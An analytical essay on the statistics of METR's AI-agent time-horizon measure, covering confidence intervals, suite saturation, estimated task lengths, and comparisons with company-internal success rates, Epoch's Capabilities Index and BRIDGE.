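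The estimated time horizons fell for both versions of GPT-4 and rose for all five later agents, as we would expect if agents of similar ability share their errors. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days (129–211) to 131 (107–161), close to the lower end of the old interval. The doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89. The long-run growth rate was much less sensitive to the choice of tasks than the recent one. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, although METR had to reuse the original estimates for the three agents from before 2023.

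Adding more long tasks made the estimates for strong agents more precise. The upper limit of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated time horizon to 2.3 times. Newer agents' time horizons have since come close enough to the length of the suite's longest tasks that their intervals are wide again.

### Too few families

Bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow when there are few independent groups to resample. Resampling three families can produce only ten different combinations. In the simple case of averaging normally distributed family results, a percentile interval is about 37% too narrow with five families, 9% with 20 and 2% with 79.

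METR's current suite has enough families by this standard, but an agent's horizon doesn't depend on all of them equally. A strong agent passes nearly everything in the families of short tasks, so its horizon depends mostly on the families of long tasks, which are far fewer. A strong agent's interval may therefore be too narrow, even though it is already very wide. The earliest agents have a similar problem at the short end of the task range. In Zhao's analysis of the original suite, the number of usable families ranged from five to 49, depending on the agent.

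### Other ways to get an interval

A random-effects model, such as Model 2 from Nguyen and Fithian, describes the variation between families and tasks with parameters instead of resampling it. Model 2 assumes that this variation follows normal distributions and estimates its size from all agents' results together. This uses the data more efficiently than bootstrapping one agent at a time. Because the agents share difficulty estimates, the model also accounts for the way the chance selection of tasks affects them all. However, its intervals can be unreliable if the assumed distributions are wrong. When Nguyen and Fithian test whether their models predict better than the baseline, they treat the 79 families as the independent units.

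Moss's Bayesian model also includes the trend. Fitting it produces thousands of plausible sets of values for the abilities, difficulties and growth rate. The middle 95% of a quantity's values across those sets is its 95% credible interval. Uncertainty about a single task's difficulty carries through to the forecast without a separate second stage. Given the model and priors, the true value has a 95% chance of being in the interval, but the priors can have a large influence when there are few long tasks. In March 2026, METR listed a fully Bayesian analysis among the changes it had yet to make.

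A third method drops the logistic curve. One forum commenter estimated an agent's success rate at each point on a fine grid of task lengths by local linear regression, which mainly uses tasks of similar length. The confidence set is every length at which the data can't rule out a 50% success rate. The method has no natural point estimate, so the commenter plotted the median of each set. The intervals were somewhat wider than METR's, and the overall trend was similar.

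The extra width shows how much of METR's precision comes from the assumed curve. When METR fits a logistic curve, an agent's results on ten-minute tasks help determine where the curve crosses 50%, even if that is at ten hours. The local method relies on the few tasks near ten hours. For an agent that still passes most of the longest tasks, the local method could rule out short horizons but would have no data to set an upper limit.

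## Agents that succeed on most of the suite

When METR released Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, it acknowledged that it already had relatively few tasks that the newest agents couldn't do. The estimate depends on an agent's failures as much as its successes. If an agent passed every task, the results would be the same whether its horizon was slightly longer than the longest task or a hundred times longer.

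### How much one task reveals

We learn little from a run whose outcome we could have predicted. Fisher information measures how much we can learn about an unknown quantity from a result, and it has a simple expression under METR's formula.

Let y be 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let p be the probability of success. If we change log h slightly, the log-likelihood of the run changes at a rate of β(y − p). This rate is zero on average, and its variance is the Fisher information that the run provides about the log horizon:

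information = β² × p(1 − p)

The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5, so the most informative tasks are those exactly as long as the horizon. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.9:

| Human time | Chance of success | Information, compared with a 12-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 30 hours | 30% | 85% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 100% |
| 4 hours | 73% | 79% |
| 72 minutes | 89% | 40% |
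| 7 minutes | 98% | 6% |
| 43 seconds | 99.8% | 0.8% |

About 16 seven-minute tasks provide as much information as one 12-hour task. Tasks that are too hard also provide little information, so METR needed tasks lasting a few seconds to measure GPT-2.

Information from independent runs adds up, and the standard error of the log horizon is one over the square root of the total information. With one run on each of 25 tasks as long as the horizon, the standard error is 1/√(25 × 0.2025), or 0.44, so the 95% interval extends a factor of 2.4 in each direction. If the 25 tasks were a hundredth as long as the horizon, the interval would extend a factor of more than 30 in each direction.

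### The cost of an unknown slope

These calculations assume we know the slope, but METR estimates it from the same results. This matters a great deal when all the tasks are shorter than the agent's horizon, and hardly at all when the horizon is near the middle of the suite's task lengths.

Imagine a suite with 50 independent tasks at each of four lengths: 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 minutes. Each agent has a slope of 0.9 and attempts each task once. The standard large-sample approximation gives these 95% intervals:

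| Agent's 50% horizon | Interval with a known slope | Interval with an unknown slope |
|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | factor of 1.6 either way | factor of 1.6 either way |
| 1,000 minutes (17 hours) | factor of 1.7 | factor of 1.8 |
| 10,000 minutes (a working month) | factor of 2.5 | factor of 13 |

The third agent passes about 89% of the longest tasks. This fits either a steep curve that soon falls to 50% or a shallow one that reaches 50% only on much longer tasks. A slope of 1.2 would give a horizon of 94 hours, and a slope of 0.6 would give 527 hours.

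Only the shorter tasks can distinguish the two curves, and the curves make nearly the same predictions for those tasks. The steep curve predicts that the agent will pass 99% of 100-minute tasks, and the shallow one predicts 97%. Over 50 such tasks, the difference is about one failure. A single careless mistake or faulty scoring program could therefore change the time horizon estimate severalfold.

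If the model used one slope for all agents, weaker agents' results would help determine it, and the intervals would be closer to those in the middle column. That precision would depend on the strong agent really having the same slope as the others.

### From 12 hours to an unreliable measurement

Claude Opus 4.6 was the first agent severely affected by this problem. METR added it to its chart on 20 February, three weeks after releasing the new suite. After METR corrected its regularisation error in March, the agent's estimated horizon was about 12 hours. According to Cotra, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit was 5.5 times the estimate, compared with 2.3 times for Opus 4.5 on the same suite. It was also more than twice as long as the longest task, so it came entirely from extending fitted curves past the data.

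Opus 4.6 reliably passed only four of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. It passed another ten at least once and never passed the other five. Cotra concluded that it was really hard to distinguish between levels of capability in this range.

The agent's shallow slope, about 0.6, also made the estimate less precise. Information is proportional to the square of the slope, so a task at the horizon provides less than half as much as it would with a slope of 0.9. If we already knew the slope, 27 independent runs on 12-hour tasks would give an interval roughly as wide as Cotra's. METR uses about a thousand runs to evaluate an agent.

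On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic system, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The suite's longest tasks are less than twice that long. With a slope of 0.9, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would pass 36% of 30-hour tasks, so the suite has no tasks that such an agent would nearly always fail.

A suite in this state can still provide a useful lower limit. The lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was about the same as METR's January estimate for Opus 4.5, and it depends on task lengths that the suite covers. The upper end depends mostly on how the curve continues at lengths where the suite has no tasks.

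### Four tasks and a 40% drop

A few results can determine an estimate near the end of the suite. Dropping the 34 public tasks (28 from HCAST, five from RE-Bench and one from SWAA) cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Opus 4.5 had already passed all but six of these tasks on every run, so most of them could hardly distinguish it from Opus 4.6.

In METR's March note, Barry compares the two agents on those six tasks. Neither agent ever passed one of them, and another was the symbolic regression task that Opus 4.6 suddenly learned to solve. The other four came from RE-Bench:

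| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| nanogpt_chat_rl | 0% | 100% |
| rust_codecontests_inference | 25% | 100% |
| small_scaling_law | 25% | 86% |
| fix_embedding | 50% | 100% |

These gains add up to fewer than three extra tasks passed. But RE-Bench tasks have a nominal length of eight hours, close to the agent's horizon, so each one gives nearly as much information about the horizon as a task can. Without them, the agent's record on long tasks looked much worse.

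Most other agents' 50% horizons barely changed. Their 80% horizons changed more, and most recent agents had somewhat shorter 80% horizons on the private tasks alone.

Developers could have trained on the public tasks, although each comes with a request not to. Barry thinks it more likely that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems. It also did particularly well on other tasks of this type in Anthropic's own tests. Barry adds that using only private tasks would have been reasonable from the start. METR would then have reported a horizon of about seven hours instead of 12, from the same agent and mostly the same runs.

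### Training for the kinds of task in the suite

Some critics argue that developers could exploit this sensitivity to a few tasks. Only 14 tasks in the original suite took people between one and four hours, and the leading agents' horizons were in that range for most of 2025. The paper that introduced HCAST describes the topics of its tasks, and many of the tasks in this range are security exercises or machine learning projects. A developer could write or buy training problems of the same kinds without seeing any of METR's private tasks. It might also raise its agent's horizon unintentionally by training the agent to write software, for which there is a large market.

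Claude 3.7 Sonnet may illustrate the same effect in reverse. It passed around 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR estimated its horizon at 59 minutes, partly because it failed all the tasks lasting two to four hours. There were only six of these, mostly security exercises. One critic suspects, though nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed it, that Anthropic had avoided training the system to hack. If so, a policy about one dangerous skill would have lowered the estimate for software work in general.

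METR found that most agents do not do noticeably worse on its private tasks than on its public ones. Agents trained on the public tasks should show such a gap, so this is evidence against the simplest form of cheating. It also fits Anthropic's denial that it had trained on those tasks.

Comparing results on public and private tasks can't detect training on similar problems, because such training would improve both. Results from other kinds of work would be better evidence. METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, though with very different horizons, so the growth isn't confined to the task types in this suite. This supports the general trend more than any one agent's estimate, since a developer could still concentrate on software for a particular release.

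The critics also suspected that the logistic curve itself produces the exponential trend. A METR researcher replied that many other curves fitted to the same results give the same trend.

If training on security exercises makes an agent better at them, a longer time horizon on those tasks is correct. But the agent may not have improved equally at work it wasn't trained on, so a sudden jump caused by a few similar tasks is less informative to a user than a gain spread across many task families.

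### The November update

By November 2026, the leading agents' time horizons were longer than Time Horizon 1.1 could measure. Kinniment and colleagues write that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Their update has separate appendices on estimating task difficulty and on time horizon diagnostics.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news outlet The Information, reports that recent agents, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take people about a working week. It also reports that the length of the tasks leading agents can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

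That is about 110 days, which is between the two recent doubling times from Time Horizon 1.1 (131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024), so it gives no clear sign that growth has sped up or slowed down.

If the working week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, it also fits the earlier estimates. A horizon that started at 12 hours when Opus 4.6 came out in February and doubled every 3.6 months would reach 40 hours in a little over six months. But this is weak confirmation, because the interval for Opus 4.6 already included 40 hours. Those data would also have been compatible with an agent that had half or twice the horizon of Opus 4.6.

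In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she gave an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. By March, she guessed that it would be over 100 hours on tasks like METR's, if anyone could measure it. She also expected her colleagues to struggle to create enough new tasks of a similar kind because agents' horizons were growing so fast.

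The new results are less impressive on tasks that can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and AI systems did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon on checkable tasks therefore doesn't mean that an agent can do a week of a researcher's work.

### How many longer tasks would be enough

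The Fisher information formula gives a rough idea of what a suite needs to measure a 40-hour horizon. Suppose the agent's slope is 0.9 and the tasks range from 13 to 120 hours, a factor of three on either side of the horizon, evenly spread on a logarithmic scale. On average, each task would provide 93% of the maximum information. Because as many tasks lie above the horizon as below it, not knowing the slope would add almost no uncertainty to the horizon estimate.

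A 95% interval extending a factor of two in each direction would require about 43 such tasks with one run each. If six runs per task provide as much information as 1.4 independent runs, as they did for GPT-5 near its horizon, about 30 tasks would be enough, and narrowing the interval to a factor of 1.5 would take about 90. These are minimum figures because they assume that every task comes from a different family.

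Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but none takes longer than 30 hours. The 30 new tasks would soon become too easy as well. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the leading horizon would grow from 40 hours to 120 in less than six months. METR would then need tasks lasting up to nine working weeks to keep the same range around the horizon.

Human baselines would be very expensive for tasks this long. The tasks in the example would take about 48 hours on average, so four successful attempts at each of 30 tasks would require around 5,800 hours of skilled work. The human attempts for METR's 2025 paper took 2,529 hours in total. Some people would also fail or quit after several days, and METR would have to pay them without getting a usable time.

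### Why estimated lengths matter more

The alternative is to estimate the lengths, as METR did for 26 of the 31 long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1. Errors in those estimates matter little for an agent with a 30-minute horizon, but for an agent with a 40-hour horizon, the most informative tasks are also the ones whose lengths are least certain.

Random errors in the task lengths would be tolerable with enough tasks. If each of the 30 lengths had an independent error as large as Barry measured for METR's estimates, the interval would become about 14% wider, the same increase ErnestScribbler found for the existing data. Errors in the same direction are more serious. If METR's researchers overestimated every long task by 50%, the horizon would be about 50% too long, and adding more tasks estimated in the same way wouldn't correct this.

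A few complete baselines would therefore be valuable even if METR couldn't afford them for every task. If people finished ten randomly chosen long tasks, METR could compare their times with the earlier estimates and adjust the remaining estimates for any consistent error. The tasks would have to be chosen at random because those that people are most willing to attempt and finish are probably shorter than they look.

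Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading horizons together with their diagnostic plots, especially when a suite grows to include longer tasks. If the plots showed that three-week tasks were no harder for agents than one-week tasks, METR would know to check those lengths first.

### Long projects made of shorter ones

Longer tasks also have to be single pieces of work, like the ones already in METR's suite. Cotra points out that most realistic tasks have trouble meeting this requirement once they take weeks. Several people couldn't usefully split the debugging of one failing test. A day-long task, such as writing a simple browser game, is easier to divide, but its parts keep affecting one another. A month-long software project may go faster with a plan and a team, and projects that take years of work nearly always consist of smaller stages.

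If every long project could be divided this way, agents that reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to handle projects of any size, with some dividing up the work and others doing the parts. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, since planning a six-month project precisely enough for people with no view of the whole to carry it out might itself be a two-month task. But she thinks it could work for a surprisingly large share of software projects, because agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams do.

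By early 2026, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and moved a large game to a new platform, each of which would take a person weeks or months. These projects were extremely well specified, and Cotra thinks agents' horizons on such work were already over 100 hours when METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. A suite made up mainly of long, precisely specified projects would therefore give much longer horizons than one whose tasks leave more for the agent to work out. Precise specifications also make automatic scoring easier, so an evaluator in a hurry to add long tasks is likely to add too many of this kind.

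One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the working time of one person. A project that takes one person a month but a team only a week would then count as a one-week task. The scale would better reflect the work that can't be divided among people, but METR would have to hire whole teams instead of individual baseliners, or rely even more on estimates.

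## Tasks where human time is missing or predicts poorly

METR's method works only where human time predicts agents' success. If longer tasks aren't clearly harder for agents than shorter ones, the success curve is nearly flat, and the length at which it crosses 50% means little.

On METR's own suite, a typical slope is about 0.6 logits per doubling of task length. Suppose one agent passes 60% of one-hour tasks and another passes 40%. With a slope of 0.6, the first agent's horizon is 96 minutes and the second's is 38 minutes. With a slope of 0.1, the horizons are 17 hours for the first and 4 minutes for the second. With a slope of zero, neither agent has a horizon. Nguyen and Fithian found that the pass-rate curve is nearly flat for METR tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, and there was no reason to expect human time to predict success better on other kinds of work.

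### Nine benchmarks from other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, applied the method to nine existing benchmarks, mostly using scores that others had already published. Several of the benchmarks are multiple choice, so METR added a guessing floor, c, as in the three-parameter model:

p = c + (1 − c) × σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Where METR had results for individual tasks, or for groups such as easy, medium and hard, it estimated both the horizon h and the slope β by maximum likelihood. METR left a benchmark out of the main analysis if more than half of the AI systems on it had a slope below 0.25. At that slope, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28.

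Many benchmarks publish just one overall percentage per system. One number can't determine two parameters, so METR fixed the slope at 0.6 and searched for the horizon at which the predicted average score equals the real one. The result depends heavily on that assumption when an agent scores far from 50%. For example, suppose an agent scores 90% on a benchmark where every question takes people 30 minutes:

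| Assumed slope | Horizon without guessing | Horizon with four answer options |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 221 h | 90 h |
| 0.6 | 6 h 20 min | 4 h 20 min |
| 1.2 | 1 h 47 min | 1 h 28 min |

When METR compared the shortcut with the full method on its own suite, the two horizons were usually within 25% of each other and always within a factor of two. The shortcut did worse on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems whose true slope is much steeper than 0.6. It gave o4-mini, a high-scoring OpenAI system, far too long a horizon on those problems.

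METR also had to estimate the human times. Thomas Kwa timed himself on problems from MATH, a collection of contest questions. For the AIME, a three-hour American contest with 15 questions, he assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. METR then lengthened the times to allow for people who would get the answer wrong. On OSWorld, which tests computer use from screenshots, people succeed 72% of the time, so METR divided every time by 0.72. For the AIME, it assumed that a strong contestant has a 98% chance of answering the first question correctly and a 10% chance on the last. Dividing by 0.10 would turn a last question allotted 24 minutes into a four-hour task.

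METR excludes failed attempts from its software times. Four hours on the AIME and four hours on HCAST are therefore different quantities, and small differences between fields could come from how METR obtained the times.

The largest differences are too big for that explanation. In 2025, the leading systems had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more on software, science questions and maths contests, with doubling times of two to six months. Their horizons on visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, growing at a similar rate but about two years behind. The OSWorld paper attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, but METR doubts that this explains the equally poor results on WebArena, where agents can read the page's underlying structure instead of looking at it.

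Tesla's self-driving software improved more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. METR used a separate method for it because the average time between failures is already a meaningful measure for a car. In its January 2026 note, METR mentioned that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes at making coffee in the real world.

A time horizon therefore needs to be stated for a specific field. The nine benchmarks also leave out most paid work. METR points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks hardly test.

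### Long videos and expensive jobs

Video length, the obvious measure of task length on video benchmarks, predicts success poorly. On Video-MME, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes, so the log-odds of success fell by only about 0.15 per doubling of video length. Extrapolating this trend, METR calculated that the system would fall below 50% only on videos more than 1,000 minutes long, a figure that reflects the flat slope more than the system's ability.

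To check whether long videos just contain more irrelevant footage, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions of CG-Bench, which has labels for the parts of each video needed for the answer. The success rate fell by 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of the relevant footage, with a 95% interval from a drop of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3. METR suspects that questions about long videos require about as many steps as questions about short ones, because they refer to a similar number of moments.

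These results don't show that human time fails to predict difficulty for video, because a video's length is also a poor guide to human time. A person can skip through an hour-long film and find the answer in two minutes. METR looked for measured human times on these questions and couldn't find any.

SWE-Lancer consists of real freelance software jobs, each with the price the client paid. More expensive jobs should on average take more hours, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant correlation with price. This surprised METR, since the work seems close to that in HCAST and SWE-bench Verified, and in January 2026 Kwa still didn't know the reason. Price may be a poor measure of hours because it also reflects the client's budget and the job's urgency. Alternatively, long freelance jobs might be no harder for agents than short ones. Telling these explanations apart would require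 timing people on the jobs.

Human time can become a worse predictor of failure on a benchmark as agents improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it predicted the failures of GPT-4 Turbo well but those of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro poorly. Once an agent gets nearly everything right, faulty answer keys may cause many of its remaining failures, and these can occur on short questions as easily as on long ones. METR suggested a full item response analysis to find out whether such errors explained the long horizon and shallow slope of OpenAI's o3-mini.

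### From tidy tasks to messy ones

Task length predicts success less well when tasks also differ in messiness. Kwa and colleagues rated the messiness of their HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, which scored an average of 3.2 out of 16, with none above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

If the drop of eight percentage points in success per point of messiness continued up to a rating of 12, a task with that rating would have a success rate 70 points lower than an average METR task. Most agents' success rates near their horizons are below 70%, so the linear trend can't hold that far outside the data. The trend still suggests that horizons on ordinary research could be much shorter than on METR's suite.

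Messiness may affect the growth rate less. Kwa and colleagues found that agents improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half. If that held for even messier tasks, agents would reach a given horizon on messy work later, but the doubling time would be the same.

### Research work inside AI companies

In autumn 2026, AI companies began publishing figures on how agents do at their own research. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described a classifier, itself an AI agent, that judged whether coding agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated they would take a person. A November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, measured how coding agents were speeding up research and where they remained uneven. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success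 Rates Vary by Task* (2026), it gave these rates of success without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

We can fit METR's curve to these numbers by placing each group at the geometric midpoint of its range. For October, this gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. By then, the leading agents' horizons on METR's tasks had been above 12 hours for months.

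In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues from this gap that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do in practice. By his calculation, METR-style 80% horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for the same systems, and 41 times as long as Google's. His other ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

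Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end. Google has automated some parts of the work, but people remain involved.

Neither company set out to repeat METR's measurement, and the differences matter. METR runs an agent on a fixed list of tasks, whereas OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate. They probably avoid delegating tasks they expect an agent to fail, which raises the success rate. As agents improve, researchers may delegate harder work, which lowers it. OpenAI cautioned that changes in what researchers delegated could have affected the comparison between March and October. When METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, it similarly stressed the need to define which distribution of tasks a horizon describes.

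Agents' success rates also vary widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs and 25% of the time when writing the code that serves its AI models to users. A research group that did more monitoring would appear to have better agents, even if the agents were the same.

Success rates also depend on whether tasks completed with human help count as successes. In TechRadar's summary of Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the 25% becomes a 75% failure rate on such coding tasks, but that 75% includes any task that an agent finished after a researcher stepped in. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention, so counting only unaided successes would cut the success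 rate for tasks of that length by more than half.

METR's agents also work without help, but METR writes the task instructions with that in mind. A researcher who can correct an agent later has less reason to spell everything out at the start. METR's suite has no tasks in which a person gives the agent several rounds of instructions, so it can't be used to measure how much this difference matters.

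It is also possible that OpenAI's estimates of human time refer to a researcher who already knows the code, in which case the same work would take a METR baseliner much longer. In METR's comparison on its own repository, newcomers were 5 to 18 times slower than maintainers. At that rate, 12 minutes of an insider's time would be 1 to 3.6 hours of a newcomer's, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to between about twofold and sevenfold. This correction is very uncertain because the comparison covered only a handful of issues.

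Some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible. People had completed most of the tasks in METR's 2025 suite, so those were possible, but researchers often try things that nobody could make work. If 15% of delegated tasks were impossible, an agent would reach 80% overall only at task lengths where it passed 94% of the rest. With a slope of 0.6, that alone would make the 80% horizon about a fifth as long.

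OpenAI's classifier can make mistakes as well, and in the September report OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was unclear. METR mostly uses scoring programs, which can give scores that are too high. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores. This is evidence that part of the gap is real.

Naam also argues that the internal 80% horizon is growing much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart. The two groups in OpenAI's table give this some support, since the same calculation puts the 80% horizon at 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. But the 50% horizon rose from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling about every five months. Figures for tasks of several hours are also a weak basis for estimating a horizon of a few minutes. If agents had passed 30% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October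 instead of 35%, the calculated 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes.

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development work Claude leads. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), that share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index weights tasks by human working time, but we can't convert it into a time horizon because it measures a share of work.

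### Learning difficulty from the agents

When a task suite has no human times, an analyst can use ordinary item response theory to estimate agents' abilities and tasks' difficulties jointly from the agents' own results. The data form a table with a row for each task and a column for each agent. Agents don't all need to attempt the same tasks, as long as the sets they attempt overlap enough to link all the results.

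Exam boards estimate the difficulty of a question from the answers of thousands of mostly unrelated candidates. AI evaluators have only a few dozen systems, many of them successive versions from the same developer. If only the strongest of five agents passes a task, the task is probably harder than most of the others, but evaluators can infer little else about its difficulty. If all five fail, the difficulty estimate has no upper limit without a prior.

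Related systems can also bias comparisons between agents that attempted different tasks, which is harder to notice. If one agent attempted only coding tasks, another attempted only security tasks, and each passed half, we can compare them only by using other agents that attempted both sets to estimate which is harder. If those linking agents passed half of each set, the sets look equally hard and the two agents tie. But if the linking agents come from a developer that avoids security training, they might pass half of the coding tasks and only 27% of the security tasks. The security set would then look one logit harder, and the security agent's estimated ability would be one logit higher than the coding agent's, although neither agent's results have changed.

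Ten agents from one developer would share this weakness, so adding more of them would make the estimate look more certain without making it more accurate. METR's fit avoids the problem because each agent's horizon depends only on its own results and the human times.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI applies joint estimation to whole benchmarks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues treat each benchmark as if it were a single question with a fractional score. With C for a system's capability, D for a benchmark's difficulty and α for its slope, their model is

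score = σ(α_benchmark × (C_system − D_benchmark))

They find the values by least squares, with a penalty on extreme parameters. Overlapping results link benchmarks that no single system has taken. In the following invented example, all slopes are 1, and the figures in brackets are predictions:

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 73% | 27% | (12%) |
| Newer system | (95%) | 73% | 50% |

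If we set the difficulty of Benchmark 1 to 0, the older system's score of 73% on it implies a capability of 1. The older system scores 27% on Benchmark 2, so that benchmark's difficulty is 2. The newer system scores 73% on Benchmark 2, so its capability is 3. It scores 50% on Benchmark 3, so that benchmark's difficulty is also 3. The model can then predict the two missing scores, the older system's on Benchmark 3 and the newer system's on Benchmark 1.

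An error in one estimate carries over to the next. If the newer system's developer had trained it specifically for Benchmark 2, the estimates of its capability and of Benchmark 3's difficulty would both be too high. Real data have many overlapping benchmarks, which reduces errors of this kind, but the effect of a weakness shared by most benchmarks of a period would remain.

This approach needs no human times or results for individual tasks, so it can use the scores developers already publish. But it can't show when half of a benchmark is easy and the other half nearly impossible, because it uses a single percentage for the whole benchmark.

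The index has no units of time, but Epoch's capability scores correlate with METR's horizons across systems, so an analyst can convert one into the other. Naam uses such a conversion to get his METR-style horizons, including an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading system at the start of September 2026. METR warned in May that it couldn't reliably measure even 50% horizons above 16 hours, so there were no trustworthy measurements at that level to calibrate the conversion. This is another reason for caution about the ratios he calculates from the 26.7-hour figure, which are 133 for OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 for Google's.

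### BRIDGE

Liu and colleagues sought to keep both the detail of single tasks and the unit of human time. Their method, BRIDGE, works in three steps:

1. Fit a two-parameter model to the results of many AI systems on many benchmarks together, giving each task a difficulty and a slope.
2. For METR's tasks, which have human times, fit a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time.
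3. Use that line to convert the difficulties of all the other tasks into predicted human times.

Besides METR's 170 tasks, they used real software issues from SWE-bench Verified, machine learning competitions from MLE-bench, professional work from GDPval, and security challenges from Cybench. A system passed a METR task if it succeeded in at least half of its runs. They split each MLE-bench competition into three tasks: submitting a valid entry, beating the median competitor, and winning a medal. GDPval has no automatic scoring, so they used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to judge the work.

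The combined table was only 51% full. To see whether the gaps mattered, Liu and colleagues deleted more results at random and refitted the model. The new difficulty estimates had a rank correlation with the original ones of 0.97 after half of the results were deleted and 0.94 after 70% were deleted. The fit can therefore tolerate missing results, but this test doesn't show what would happen with a different set of systems, since every system kept some of its results.

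Cybench gave the most precise check on the predicted times, because it records how long the first team in each competition took to solve each challenge. BRIDGE's predictions were within a factor of two of that time for 92.3% of the tasks. Within this range it was less good at telling quick challenges from slow ones, with an R² of 0.45. Two simpler methods did worse. Converting each task's average success rate into a time gave times that were much too short. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, when asked to estimate the times from the task descriptions, put the tasks in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times.

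Annotators sorted the issues in SWE-bench Verified into four time ranges, from under 15 minutes to over four hours. BRIDGE's predictions rose from each range to the next and matched the annotations better than the other methods did. The AI systems' direct estimates varied too little to separate the longer issues well. The same problem could affect anyone who uses an AI classifier to estimate human time, as OpenAI may have done for its internal tasks.

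It is less clear that BRIDGE should have matched these times. The first team to solve a security challenge is faster than a typical skilled person, so a method calibrated on METR's baseliners should predict longer times than those Cybench recorded. The SWE-bench annotations are also too short for newcomers to the code, by a factor of about eight on the easiest issues. BRIDGE's predictions may match both sets of times because these tasks are easier for agents than METR tasks of the same length, which would shorten the predictions and offset the difference in human times.

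BRIDGE's growth estimate agrees with METR's. Liu and colleagues took the best system in each two-month period and found that the 50% horizon doubled about every six months. They estimated horizons of roughly 1.4 to 2.5 hours for the best systems of 2025. Both the tasks and the calibration came partly from METR, so this isn't fully independent confirmation.

BRIDGE's ranking differed from Epoch's at the top, placing Claude Opus 4.5 above Gemini 3 Pro, which Epoch's index ranked first. Liu and colleagues think the difference probably comes from the choice of benchmarks.

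The main weakness of BRIDGE is its third step, which assumes that the line fitted to METR's software tasks holds everywhere. This assumption would have failed for visual computer use in 2025, where agents' horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software. A task that took a person two minutes was about as hard for agents as a software task that took one and a half to three hours. BRIDGE would have predicted the longer time, and nothing in the agents' results would have revealed the mistake. Its prediction is the length of a METR task of equal difficulty, which matches human time only in fields where difficulty and human time are related as they are in METR's tasks.

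### Units, data and dependence on other agents

| | METR's time horizon | Epoch Capabilities Index | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Human working time | Points on its own scale | Human time, converted from difficulty |
| Human data needed | A time for every task | None | Times for one calibration set |
| AI data needed | One agent's runs on each task | Overall scores of many systems on overlapping benchmarks | Results of many systems on single tasks |
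| Effect of adding another system | Leaves earlier estimates unchanged | Can shift all estimates | Can shift all estimates |

METR's July 2025 shortcut belongs in the first column, but it can work with only rough human times and one overall score per system if we assume a value for the slope.

The most useful method depends on what is missing. Epoch's index is suited to ranking systems that have taken different tests. BRIDGE can estimate task lengths at little expense when the tasks are close to METR's software suite. However, it leaves out tasks that every system fails, and evaluators of strong agents most need lengths for those tasks. Neither method can show whether human time predicts success in an unfamiliar field, because that requires human times from that field.

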